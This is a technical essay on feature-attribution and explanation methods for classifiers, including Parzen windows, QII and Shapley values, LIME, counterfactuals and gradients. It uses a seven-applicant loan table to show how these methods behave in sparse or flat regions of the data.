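The variance formula fails at H. If we estimate the density there from the other six applicants, the expected number of records within two bandwidths is 4 × 10⁻¹¹. With $\tau^2=0.25$, the formula then gives a variance above six billion for the estimated probability, but a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

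The formula assumes that the window contains many records. *Nonparametric Regression under Cluster Sampling* requires the density at the point of interest to be strictly positive. *Nonparametric estimation of the derivative of the regression function* (2016) compares estimators of a slope and finds that the derivative of the Nadaraya–Watson estimator has the smallest variance in large samples. Its proof that the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution also requires a positive density. Even where the density is positive, these results may not hold for a small table, because they describe what happens as the number of records grows without limit. *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Regression* notes that the classic bias formula, which Murray Rosenblatt published in 1969, holds for infinite samples and a vanishing bandwidth and becomes less accurate as the bandwidth grows.

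When no record lies within a few bandwidths of a point, the smooth estimate turns into a nearest-neighbour rule that gives the point the label of its closest record. This happens because Gaussian weights depend on the square of the distance, so small differences in distance become large ratios between weights. D is only 0.14 closer to H than F is, but gets 2.7 times the weight. E is 0.99 further away than D and gets about 1/1,800 of D's weight.

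The estimate therefore does not look uncertain in such places. Without H's own record, the estimated probability of approval at H is 99.96%, higher than anywhere among the six other applicants, because D and F happen to be closest and the lender approved both. Someone who took a probability near 0 or 1 as a sign of good evidence would trust this estimate more than the one at B.

### More features, fewer neighbours

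H is isolated in a table with two features, but with many features nearly every record is isolated. Suppose records are spread evenly and we want a box around the point of interest that contains 1% of them. The box must cover 10% of each feature's range with two features and 63% with ten, so with ten it is hardly local.

Statisticians measure the effect of extra features by how quickly the error falls as records are added. According to *Lecture 19*, notes from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, the best possible mean squared error for a function with β bounded derivatives and $d$ features falls in proportion to $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of records. This rate applies to both density estimation and regression. With β = 2, the exponent is −0.8 for one feature and −0.29 for ten.

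*The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online course notes, converts such rates into sample sizes. Matching the accuracy of 100 records with one feature takes 251 records with two features, 631 with three and 63,096 with eight. These figures ignore constants that also change with the number of features, so they show the pattern but not how many records a lender would need.

Suppose the data follow a standard bell curve in every feature and we estimate the density at its peak with the best possible Gaussian window. Keeping the mean squared error below a tenth of the squared density takes 4 records with one feature, 19 with two, 768 with five and about 842,000 with ten. Records are most plentiful at the peak, so the same relative accuracy in the tails takes many more.

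Slopes are even harder to estimate. Given the variance above and a bias of order σ², the mean squared error of a slope falls at best in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+6)}$, if the function is smooth enough. This is the rate for estimating the function itself with two more features, so explaining a decision based on eight features is in this sense as hard as making a prediction based on ten.

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2011), a set of lecture notes, reports that no estimator can beat a rate of $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ for densities whose slope is bounded but which need not be smooth otherwise. The difficulty is therefore inherent in the estimation problem, and neither a better kernel nor a cleverer method than the Parzen window would remove it.

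These rates cover the worst case within a very broad class of functions, so they can be too pessimistic. *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* (Scott and Wand, 1991) examined the belief that kernel methods are of little use beyond a few dimensions, and found that the required sample sizes are substantially smaller if we measure absolute error instead of squared error. Real features are also often correlated. If annual income, monthly income and tax paid rise together, the three columns behave much like one, and records have closer neighbours than the number of columns suggests.

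### Widening the window

The obvious fix is to widen the window until it includes enough records. The table shows the Parzen vector at H for several bandwidths, with income first.

| σ | H's record left out | H's record included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.0007, −0.0003) | (0.000, 0.000) |
| 2 | (0.033, −0.007) | (0.0007, 0.0004) |
| 4 | (0.022, −0.001) | (0.043, 0.024) |
| 10 | (0.004, −0.00004) | (0.008, 0.003) |

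At σ = 4, with H's record left out, the vector is (0.022, −0.001), which correctly points almost exactly along income. If the record stays in, years in job gets more than half as much influence as income, because H then counts as an approved applicant with very long service. A user who followed the original formula and widened the window would still get a misleading answer.

The better vector of (0.022, −0.001) contains hardly any information about applicants like H. Within the window, the six applicants have a weighted average income of 2.83 and 1.39 years in the job. For an imaginary applicant in the middle of that cluster, the same window gives (0.026, 0). H's explanation is nearly the same as the cluster's, although H earns more than three times as much. The explanation is right only because this lender treats high and low earners alike.

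A window this wide also makes the other estimates worse. When the stand-in predicts each applicant's decision from the other six at σ = 4, it gets only H's right.

Density estimation has long faced this conflict. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, illustrated it with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, which ranged from 1 to 737 days. A window of 20 days made the tail noisy because there were few long spells. A window of 60 days still left a slight bump in the tail and made the main peak too wide. Silverman also used seven points to show how the bumps centred on each point add up to an estimate, but warned that it is not usually appropriate to estimate a density from so few. That warning also applies to the seven loan applicants.

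Adaptive methods vary the window's width, making it wide at H and narrow at B. This protects B's explanation, but H's explanation would still come from the cluster, because a wide window at H reaches no other data.

### Two lenders with the same table

Suppose a second lender also refuses everyone with an income of 2.5 or less. But it approves applicants who earn more than 5 only if they have been in the job for more than three years, perhaps because it distrusts high salaries in new jobs. H is the only applicant who earns more than 5, and H has been in the job for six years, so the second lender makes the same seven decisions as the first.

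The right explanations of H's approval are now quite different for the two lenders. If H changed jobs and kept the same income, the first lender would still approve the loan and the second would refuse it. With unlimited, evenly spread records and σ = 3, a Parzen window at H would give (0.013, 0) for the first lender, where income is the only influence, and (0.004, 0.073) for the second, where years in job matter about eighteen times as much as income.

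As with the earlier lender who also rewarded long service, a data-only method cannot distinguish the two lenders, so it must explain H's approval in the same way for both. Its vector must therefore be wrong for at least one of them by at least half the distance between the two correct vectors. Half that distance is 0.037 here, about three times the whole influence of income under the first lender. This argument does not depend on windows, weights or axioms, so it applies to Parzen vectors, MIM, counterfactual influence and any other data-only method.

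There is similar ambiguity near B, but less of it. The table allows any threshold between 2 and 3, so two lenders could disagree about an applicant who earns 2.4, but both would approve one who earns 3 and refuse one who earns 2. Around H, a hidden condition could cover a large area that contains no records.

More data can resolve the ambiguity only if they include applicants about whom the two lenders disagree, namely those who earn more than 5 and have at most three years in the job. A single decision on such an applicant would show which rule is in use. If the lender received five such applications on average, the chance of finding none in the table would be only 0.7%. Adding a million applicants with incomes below 4 would not help, because both lenders treat them the same way.

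An assumption can also resolve it. Suppose the investigator knows that the lender compares one feature with one threshold. A and C both have one year in job but received different decisions, so the feature must be income, for H as well as for B. This conclusion is correct for the first lender, but it depends on already knowing the form of the rule. Every method that gives a definite answer at H relies on some such assumption. For a wide Parzen window, the assumption is that what holds in the cluster also holds for H.

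### The tilted face

The main published example of this failure is a photograph of a tilted face. It is one of 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces that Sliwinski and colleagues drew from a 2013 collection for research on facial expressions. They used MIM with weight $1/d^2$, a Parzen window with σ = 4.7, and a version of LIME, which fits a simple linear classifier around the point of interest. They judged each explanation by eye after brightening or darkening each pixel according to its influence.

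For an upright happy face, MIM attributed the prediction to a bright mouth with dark corners, bright eyebrows and a dark background. Moving the picture along this vector seemed to widen the smile and open the mouth slightly. The Parzen vector was similar but emphasized dark eyes more, and LIME's result looked more fragmented. All three methods failed on the tilted face. Tilted faces were scarce in the data, and the researchers add that about 12,000 pictures are few for images of 2,304 pixels with up to 256 shades each.

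The explanation for the upright face may look good even if it depends little on that particular face. With so many pixels, MIM's weight $1/d^2$ may differ little from one picture to the next. If all the weights were equal and the two classes were the same size, the MIM vector would be proportional to the average picture with the same label minus the average picture with the other label. Every happy face would then get the same explanation, which would make sense on an upright face, where the eyes and mouth are in the usual places, but not on a tilted one.

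Two other observations fit this reading. In ten more examples, the vectors for happy and sad faces tended to be similar but reversed. When the researchers increased the Parzen bandwidth, the vector approached a generic happy face.

With a small bandwidth, the vector was nearly a copy of the picture itself. The loan table shows why. At σ = 1, with H's own record included, the average is practically H for the approved applicants and practically E for the refused ones, so the vector points in the direction of H minus E, or (7, 4). For a photograph, the same calculation subtracts the closest pictures with the other label from the picture itself, so much of the original remains visible.

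A rough calculation suggests that a modest increase in the difference per pixel takes the window from full to empty, because the differences add up over 2,304 pixels. The study does not give the scale of the pixels, so this calculation assumes that brightness runs from 0 to 1. If two pictures typically differ by 0.3 per pixel, they are 14.4 apart, or about three bandwidths. Each picture then has a weight of only 0.009, but all 12,156 together outweigh the picture being explained by about 110 to 1. If a tilted face differs from the others by 0.5 per pixel, their combined weight falls to 0.03, and the picture's own label dominates.

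Two pictures are not enough to show that the tilt caused the failure. The second face differs from the first in many ways, and the researchers do not report how far either was from its neighbours. A more convincing test would rotate the upright face by a few degrees at a time and record when the explanation fails. It would also need a way to judge explanations other than by how they look. The labels came with the collection, and the study describes no classifier that produced them, so even the explanation that looks right cannot be checked against a known rule.

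### Sparse regions and flat regions

A vector near zero can result from a lack of records or from a classifier whose output does not change nearby, and the two problems have different remedies. Suppose the lender approves an eighth applicant, who has an income of 2.6 and 12 years in the job. The region is sparse, since the nearest record, H's, is 8.8 away, but the lender would refuse the loan if the applicant's income fell by 0.1. With σ = 1 and the applicant's own record included, the Parzen vector is practically zero even though the threshold is so close. Adding a few more applicants with long service and incomes around 2.5 would correct the vector.

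In a flat region with plenty of records, by contrast, more records would only confirm that the slope is zero. Baehrens and colleagues propose using second derivatives where the slope is zero, but these fail in flat regions. They don't help in sparse regions either, because they depend on the same distant records as the slope.

H's region is both sparse and flat. If the lender approved a thousand more applicants with incomes between 8 and 10 and anywhere from one to ten years in the job, H's Parzen vector at σ = 1 would still be practically zero, so the number on the user's screen would not change. But many of these applicants would have less than three years in the job, which would rule out the second lender's condition, at least at incomes like H's.

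## What does querying the model add, and can the queries be kept near the data?

An investigator could not tell from the loan table which lender looks only at income and which distrusts high salaries in new jobs. With query access, the investigator can submit an imaginary applicant with an income of 9 and one year in the job. The first lender approves the loan and the second refuses it.

Several explanation methods calculate their numbers from trials like this one, differing mainly in which imaginary applicants they use. Some use applicants close to the point of interest and may never reach a threshold, while others go further and may include people who could not exist.

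### Replacing one feature at a time

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) measures a feature's influence by replacing its value with one drawn at random. The method, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), takes four steps for a single applicant.

1. Choose a feature, such as income, and keep the applicant's other features as they are.
2. Replace the feature's value with the value from a randomly drawn record in the dataset.
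3. Submit the altered applicant to the classifier.
4. Repeat this for every record, or for a large random sample, and take the share of queries in which the decision changes.

If $c(x)$ is the decision on applicant $x$, and $(x_{-i},u_{ji})$ is that applicant with feature $i$ taken from record $j$, the influence is

$$\iota_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[c(x_{-i},u_{ji})\neq c(x)\bigr].$$

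The seven observed incomes are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9. With H's six years in the job, the lender refuses the three lowest and approves the other four, so income has an influence of 3/7, or 0.43. Replacing H's years in job with any observed value doesn't change the decision, so years in job has an influence of 0. This ranks the two features correctly, which neither the Parzen vector nor MIM did at H.

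A feature that the classifier does not use always has a QII of exactly 0, however strongly it correlates with the decisions. Datta, Sen and Zick checked this by training classifiers with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression on census data, the correlation between gender and the predictions was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it, so the correlation barely distinguished the two classifiers. The QII of gender was 0.036 with gender as an input and 0 without it.

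The size of a QII value needs careful interpretation because it depends on the other applicants as well as on the lender. C is only 0.5 above the threshold and H is 6.5 above it, but income has an influence of 3/7 for both, because three of the seven applicants earn less than 2.5. If a thousand more high earners applied, income's influence on H would fall to about 0.003, although the rule would be the same and H would be no safer.

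### Features that matter only in combination

Replacing one feature at a time can miss influence entirely. Another lender described earlier approves anyone with an income above 2.5 or more than five years in the job. H meets both conditions. Replacing either feature alone leaves the loan approved, so both features score 0, even though H would lose the loan if both were low.

Querying the model does not by itself prevent the zero influences that data-only methods can produce. Datta, Sen and Zick used QII to measure how features influenced a classifier's predictions of high or low income for 19,537 people. For more than half of them, every feature had an influence of 0.

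They address this by replacing sets of features together, taking all the new values from the same record. The influence of a set is again the share of queries that change the decision. To measure the influence of a single feature, they start from the applicant's own values, replace the features one after another, and credit each feature with the change it causes when it is replaced. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

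The table shows the results at H for the three lenders, all of whom made the same seven decisions.

| Lender approves | Income replaced | Years replaced | Both replaced | Shapley value, income | Shapley value, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 2.5 | 3/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Income above 2.5, or more than five years | 0 | 0 | 3/7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Income above 2.5, but above 5 only with more than three years | 3/7 | 6/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 0.43 |

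Data-only methods must explain all three lenders in the same way, but QII gives each a different explanation. In the last row, income has a Shapley value of 0 even though replacing it alone changes the decision in 3 of 7 cases. Replacing income first raises the share of refusals from 0 to 3/7, but replacing it after years in job lowers the share from 6/7 to 3/7, because this lender does not distrust a modest salary in a new job. These effects cancel in the average, so the separate columns are worth checking before relying on it.

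Queries also solve the sample-size problem that limits the Parzen window. According to Datta, Sen and Zick, 37,000 random replacements keep the error below 0.01 with more than 95% probability. The bound does not depend on the size of the dataset or, for a single replacement, on the number of features. But it covers only the error from sampling the replacements, not whether the altered applicants make sense.

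The computing time depends on how quickly the classifier returns predictions. On a 2016 computer, calculating the Shapley values for one person took about 7 seconds with logistic regression and 42 minutes with a support vector machine. An applicant who must type each query into a web form could not make anywhere near 37,000 queries, but a few well-chosen ones are enough when there are only two features.

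### Fitting a line to nearby queries

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates altered versions of the input, queries the classifier on each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the input. The fitted model's coefficients are the feature influences. MIM uses only existing records and does not fit a line, so it cannot fill gaps between those records.

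The linear fit is easy to work out if we draw imaginary applicants from a bell curve of width σ around the point of interest and weight them equally. With many queries and σ = 1, the slope at B approaches 0.352 for income and 0 for years in job. A Parzen window would give the same slopes if the records were dense and evenly spread. With 1,000 queries, the chance error in each slope is about 0.01, whereas the random positions of a few real applicants around B would give the slope for years in job a standard deviation of 0.12.

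With the same width at H, we would need about 25 billion imaginary applicants to expect a single refusal, so in practice every query returns an approval and the fitted line is flat. Widening the window to σ = 3 puts about 1.5% of the queries below the threshold. The slope is 0.013 for income, with a chance error of about 0.003 at 1,000 queries, and close to 0 for years in job. This works because the queries fill the gap between H and the cluster, whereas a data-only method with an equally wide window would have to rely on six distant applicants.

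The user still has to choose the width. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) note in *CID* that LIME is sensitive to both how it measures closeness and how it alters the input. At σ = 3, about 2% of the imaginary applicants around H also have a negative number of years in the job.

LIME and Shapley values can disagree without either being wrong, because they use different baselines. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) explain in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* that Shapley values divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction over everyone, whereas LIME starts from an average over similar people. Four of the seven applicants got the loan, so for H's approval, Shapley values have a difference of 3/7 to explain. The lender would approve every applicant close to H, so LIME has no difference to explain.

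### Would it help to query first and then use a data-only method?

Baehrens and colleagues assumed that the user could label new points with the classifier, so someone who wants a Parzen explanation might create more data around H. These new points, labelled by the lender's classifier, would fill the empty region, and the user would then apply the usual formulas to the enlarged table.

Querying the model works for a point that is isolated but close to a threshold, such as the applicant with an income of 2.6 and 12 years in the job. If we query the lender about many imaginary applicants spread evenly around this one, the Parzen slope for income at σ = 1 rises from almost zero to 0.397.

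Querying the model does not help at H. All the imaginary applicants nearby get the loan, so the Parzen vector is still practically zero, as it would be with a thousand more real approvals. With equal labels, MIM reduces to a pull towards the centre of the neighbouring points. If the imaginary applicants lie symmetrically around H, their pulls cancel. With weight $1/d^2$ and the six original neighbours still in the table, MIM then gives the same misleading vector as before, (−0.022, −0.074). If the new points are random, their pulls do not quite cancel and add noise to the vector.

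Queries therefore solve the problem of sparse data, but not the problem of flat predictions. To explain H's approval, a method still has to reach the threshold, however far away it is. For one feature, this is easy with query access. We keep H's six years in the job and submit incomes between 1 and 9, halving the remaining range after each answer. After ten halvings we know the threshold to within 0.01, and we can tell H that the loan would have been approved down to an income of 2.5. But most of these queries describe people with low incomes and long service, and the table contains nobody like that.

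*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) also describes this trade-off. Methods that query the model close to existing data, such as LIME, avoid strange inputs. But if the model's output changes only at a threshold far from all the data, these methods will find little influence at any observed point, even though the model's predictions vary widely.

### Queries about people who do not exist

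The queries that gave income its influence of 3/7 at H combine six years in the job with an income of 1 or 2. These imaginary applicants are at least 4 away from the nearest record, which is more than the distance between any two of the six clustered applicants. Sliwinski and colleagues objected to queries for this reason.

The problem appears in the QII study itself. In one example, the classifier predicted a low income for a 23-year-old man, mainly because of his marital status, his relationship to the rest of his household and his education. He had never married, so replacing only his household relationship could turn him into a never-married husband. The data also record education twice, as a name and as a number, so replacing only one produces a person with two different levels of education.

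Such combinations matter because a learned model was not trained on anything like them. Suppose the lender's program learned from the seven decisions to add 0.3 times the years in job to the income and approve any total above 2.95. It reproduces all seven decisions. With H's six years, it refuses an income of 1 but approves an income of 2, so income's influence on H falls from 3/7 to 1/7. QII describes both programs correctly, but the records give no reason to prefer one over the other. The difference between 3/7 and 1/7 comes entirely from how the programs treat combinations that are not in the records.

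Hooker and Mentch showed that this can distort feature rankings in permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the table and measures how much the model's errors increase. Permutation importance explains a model's overall behaviour instead of one prediction, but it creates the same kind of spliced records as QII. They generated data from a formula with ten features, in which the first five had equal effects and the ninth had an effect 1.2 times as large. The first two features had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent.

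With 2,000 records, random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same effect, and often above the ninth. Linear models ranked all the features correctly. When all ten features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly.

A smaller experiment shows how the error arises. The researchers trained random forests on 200 records with two correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome. The records lay close to a diagonal line, so none combined a high value of one feature with a low value of the other. Shuffling a column created records in these empty corners. There, each tree returned an average from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on which feature it had split on, so changing the irrelevant feature could change the prediction a great deal. With neural networks, the main problem was that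 networks trained on similar data disagreed much more in the corners than along the diagonal.

The loan table shows the same pattern, where the correlation between income and years in job is 0.90 but falls to zero without H.

Hooker and Mentch prove that shuffling ranks features correctly when applied to a linear formula, even if the features are correlated. The errors appear when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. In the simulations, more data removed these errors when the correlation was weak and reduced them when it was strong.

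The usual way of computing Shapley values also splices records, so it raises the same concern. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, extrapolates in the same way. For one person's decision, combining QII with Shapley values is equivalent to the usual calculation. QII measures how much the model's output changes when we replace a set of features, while the usual calculation measures the output when we keep a set and replace the rest, but the resulting Shapley values are the same.

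### Drawing realistic replacements

We could keep the queries near the data by replacing a feature only with values that fit the others, but this brings back the problem that the queries were supposed to solve. Suppose we replace H's income with one drawn from applicants who have also been in the job for six years, rather than from all applicants. H is the only one who has, so the replacement is always 9, the decision never changes, and income's measured influence is zero.

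Conditional Shapley values apply the same idea to sets of features. Aas and colleagues define the value of a set $S$ as the expected prediction for people who share the applicant's values on $S$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Kernel SHAP, a popular approximation, instead draws the other features as if they were independent of $S$. Aas and colleagues warn that this can give very wrong explanations when features are dependent, even for a linear model, so they estimate the conditional distribution.

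From the loan table, we can calculate both versions exactly, counting only exact matches for the conditional one. The figures for B explain why it was refused, and those for H explain why it was approved.

| Shapley values | B, income | B, years | H, income | H, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replacements | 0.571 | 0 | 0.429 | 0 |
| Conditional on exact matches | 0.536 | 0.036 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

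For B, the restriction makes little difference, since other applicants share B's income and years in job. For H, it divides the credit equally between income and years in job. H is the only applicant who earns 9 and the only one who has been in a job for six years, and the lender approved H, so the approval rate given either feature is 100%. Whichever feature comes first in the order therefore receives the whole difference of 3/7, and each comes first half the time.

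The conditional row needed no queries, because every person it refers to is in the table. If the method requires exact matches, it does not use its query access and would give the same figures for all three lenders.

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that we cannot read conditional distributions directly from data with many features or many possible values, because almost nobody shares all the relevant values. They propose either training a generative model to fill in missing features with plausible values, or training a separate model to predict the average output of the model being explained from a subset of the features. Where matching cases are missing, both methods rely on patterns learned from other cases.

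### How much does the learned pattern matter?

A simple version of such a model predicts income from years in job with a straight line and then shuffles the prediction errors among the applicants. Borgonovo and colleagues describe this as an existing method, conditional model reliance. In the loan table, the fitted line rises by 1.3 units of income per year in the job and predicts 8.63 for applicant H, who has six years. Adding each of the seven errors to this prediction gives H replacement incomes between 7.2 and 10.5. The lender would approve H at all of these incomes, so income has no influence.

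If we leave H out of the fit, the line is flat and predicts an income of 2.5 for everyone. Adding the six remaining errors to that gives H incomes of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The lender would refuse half of these, so income's influence rises from 0 to 0.5. The incomes that count as realistic for someone with six years in the job therefore depend entirely on H, the record we are trying to explain.

Borgonovo and colleagues noticed that shuffled errors can also produce values outside the range of the data, like the income of 10.5 here. Their improved version converts each feature to ranks on a bell curve, predicts and shuffles, then converts the results back, so every new value stays within the observed range. In a test with two features correlated at 0.95, the new records stayed inside the cloud of original ones. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution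 as the originals if a bell curve describes the dependence between the converted features. That is a strong assumption about a region with one applicant, and we cannot test it with the table.

They also build on accumulated local effects, a method that moves each record only a short way. It divides a feature's range into intervals, moves each record to both ends of its interval, averages the change in prediction within each interval, and adds up the averages from left to right. With boundaries at the incomes in the loan table, the curve for the first lender rises by 1 between incomes of 2 and 3 and stays level after that. The curve correctly shows that income matters and where, without moving anyone's income across the table's full range.

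However, the steps are short only where there are enough records. The last interval runs from 4 to 9 and contains D and H. To fill it, the method must query the model about an applicant who earns 9 after one year in the job, which is 5 away from the nearest record. This query is one of the least realistic, but it is also the most informative here because it exposes the lender who distrusts high salaries in new jobs.

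### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement over realistic queries is partly about whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. If two columns are duplicates and the lender's program uses only one, independent replacements give that column all the credit, while conditional replacements split the credit between both columns.

Frye and colleagues argue for keeping queries near the data. In their view, the clearest reason to avoid independent replacements is that a model may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. Another is that a developer can exploit such replacements. Because features depend on each other, the developer can change a model to stop using a sensitive feature while behaving almost identically on real people. They trained a neural network to predict high incomes from census data, then trained it further with a penalty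 for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Independent Shapley values for sex fell to zero, while conditional ones gave similar explanations for both networks.

This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a zero as proof of fairness, but the zero still correctly describes what the network reads. Datta, Sen and Zick show why that matters with the example of a moving company whose hiring system favours men. The system may use gender, or it may use the ability to lift heavy weights, which the company might defend as a business necessity under American discrimination law. Conditional values would give gender credit in both cases, so they could not show which one the system used.

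Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which finds unusual records by how easily random splits separate them, identified all of the 1%. An explanation counted as correct if it gave the five largest values to those five features. Explanations using independent replacements were wrong for a quarter of the unusual records with little noise and two thirds with more. Those using conditional replacements were wrong far less often.

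The errors arose because splicing a record centred on 0 with one centred on 1 creates a new unusual record, and the forest responds to it. Frye and colleagues knew the true distributions and did not have to estimate them, so their results show what conditional values can achieve under ideal conditions, not what they would achieve for H. They also judged answers by why the record is unusual, which is a fact about the data. That criterion suits someone who wants to find faulty records, but not someone who wants to know how the forest will respond to a new record.

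Another of their experiments directly links conditional Shapley values to data-only methods. They trained a random forest to predict from ten yes/no features whether people had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 combinations of those features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. For a good enough model, conditional values show which features predict the outcome, regardless of how the model uses them.

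Hooker and Mentch recommend similar alternatives, such as conditional replacement or training a new model without the feature, and they too found that these give correlated features less importance than their effect in the formula. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they only shuffled its values, but low when they also trained a new model on the shuffled data. Other columns probably made up for its loss. The low rank shows that a forecaster can do without temperature data, but it is little evidence of whether the original model relied on them.

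H wants to know what this lender would do, so being true to the model is the right aim. If the lender's rule is a fixed program, its refusal of an applicant with an income of 1 and six years in the job is a fact about the rule, however rare such applicants are. If the lender uses a learned model, the same refusal may be an accident of training that will never affect anyone. An explanation of H's approval could report the independent figures and how far the decisive queries were from any record. Aas and colleagues propose combining dependent features into groups, which gives a more cautious answer. Income and years in job together account for 0.43 of H's approval in both versions, which differ only in how they divide it between the two features.

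### Can a counterfactual explanation stay near the data?

Counterfactual explanations do not score features, so they avoid the problem of dividing credit. The standard method looks for the closest input with the desired label. For H, that is an income of 2.5 with six years in the job. Conti and colleagues point out that the basic formula does not penalise unrealistic combinations of features.

FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), which Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds such a restriction. It links nearby records into a network, gives priority to links through dense areas, and searches for the shortest path from the applicant to a record with the other label. The idea is that a person can more easily follow a path through situations other people have been in.

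Suppose we link applicants who are at most 1.5 apart. B then has a direct link to C, so the advice would be to raise income to 3 and keep the same years in job. H has no links, so the method returns nothing. This is better than a zero or a misleading vector, because the user can see that an answer is missing. If we allow links long enough to reach H, the path begins with a jump of at least 7.07 to D or F. Both have lower incomes and far fewer years in job, so the path would again fail to separate the two features.

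Conti and colleagues use counterfactuals to score features. Their method, Counterfactual Importance Distribution (CID), generates two sets of altered inputs. In one set the alterations change the classifier's decision, and in the other they do not. For each feature, it estimates the density of its values in each set with a Parzen window and measures how little the two densities, $p$ and $q$, overlap:

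$$d_1(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the densities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For H, suppose the generator draws incomes between 1 and 9 and years in job between 1 and 6, independently. The altered applicants who lose the loan all earn 2.5 or less and the others all earn more, so income's distance is close to 1. Years in job has nearly the same density in both sets, so CID would rank the features correctly. With 50 altered inputs in each set, the number Conti and colleagues used, chance differences would still give years in job a small positive score instead of 0.

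The Parzen window causes no trouble here because it works on one feature at a time, and the generator can supply more points whenever there are too few. But it measures the density of generated inputs, not of real people, so it doesn't rule out unrealistic ones. DiCE, the software Conti and colleagues used, alters features independently when it samples at random. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that if a generator preserved the dependence between features, the scores would reflect it too. At H, such a generator would be limited by the same shortage of records as conditional Shapley values.

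Conti and colleagues compared CID with LIME, SHAP and DiCE's own importance scores on medical data about diabetes and heart disease. One test replaced the features with their average values in order of importance and measured how far the predicted probability fell. If the explanation is good, the probability should fall early. On the diabetes data CID scored 0.54, with an interval of ±0.26, and the next best method, SHAP, scored 0.13 ± 0.14. On the heart data CID and LIME were nearly equal, at 1.80 and 1.82. The published formula averages differences between probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the calculation of the heart scores must have used some other scale.

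The test also has the weakness of the methods it compares, because it queries the classifier about spliced inputs. The researchers note that replacing values with averages may bias the results. The test would fail for H because the average income in the loan table, 3.43, is above the threshold. Replacing H's income with the average would leave the loan approved, so an explanation that correctly ranked income first would get no credit for it.

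## Do methods that read the model's internals do better far from the data?

We could explain H's approval by querying the model only when the queries reached the threshold, which meant using imaginary applicants unlike anyone in the table. With access to the model's internals, we can calculate the effect of a very small change to H's own features, without using neighbours or imaginary applicants.

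### The exact gradient

Suppose the lender's program is a logistic model, which gives each applicant a probability of approval

$$p=s(\text{income}-2.5),\qquad s(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

and approves anyone above 0.5. The decisions are the same as before, because $p$ passes 0.5 at an income of 2.5. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ for income and 0 for years in job, so the gradient is (0.235, 0) at B and (0.0015, 0) at H. H's gradient is small, but it puts income first and gives years in job exactly zero. If we deleted the other six applicants from the table, it would not change.

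The slope of the probability is small because the function $s$ flattens out at high incomes, not because records are missing. The log odds are income minus 2.5, so their slope is 1 for every applicant. If the lender's model were ten times as steep, the slope of the probability at H would be about $6\times10^{-28}$. With a hard threshold, it would be exactly zero at both B and H.

The gradient therefore does not need nearby data, but it still fails in flat regions. Decision trees and random forests consist entirely of hard thresholds, so their gradients are useless. An investigator with internal access to such a model has to read its rules instead, which is easy for a single threshold but hard for a forest of several hundred trees.

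### Two models that agree on every record

No data-only method can distinguish this lender from the one that distrusts high salaries in new jobs. A smooth version of the second lender's rule is

$$p=s(\text{income}-2.5)\,\bigl[1-s(\text{income}-5)\,s(3-\text{years})\bigr].$$

The second lender makes the same seven decisions. Its gradient at B is (0.210, 0.002), close to the first lender's, but at H it is (0.0006, 0.044). Years in job therefore have about 75 times as much influence as income at H, so the gradient distinguishes the two lenders at the applicant for whom they differ most.

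Not everyone regards this as an advantage. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) studies models that forecast a series from its earlier values, and requires that two models receive the same explanation if they agree wherever data can occur. In one of its examples, the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second value. The other adds a term that measures any departure from the fixed multiple, which is zero for all possible data. The plain gradient gave the first value an influence of 0 in the simpler model and 0.25 in the other, which the paper counts as an error.

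The loan table would have the same structure if it listed both annual and monthly income. A model could react strongly to a mismatch between the two columns without ever affecting an honest application. Someone describing how the model treats real applicants can ignore that reaction, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know what happens when somebody enters a wrong figure. If the seven records were all the data that could occur, the paper's requirement would also rule out any explanation that separates the two lenders.

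### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is a method for finding influence that the gradient at a single point misses. It starts from a reference input $x'$, called the baseline, moves in a straight line to the point of interest $x$, and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$r_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The values $r_i$ add up to the difference between the model's outputs at $x$ and $x'$, a property called completeness. For the first lender, with B as the baseline, income receives a value of 0.62 for H's approval and years in job receives 0. The line from B to H crosses the threshold, so the model's flatness around H no longer matters.

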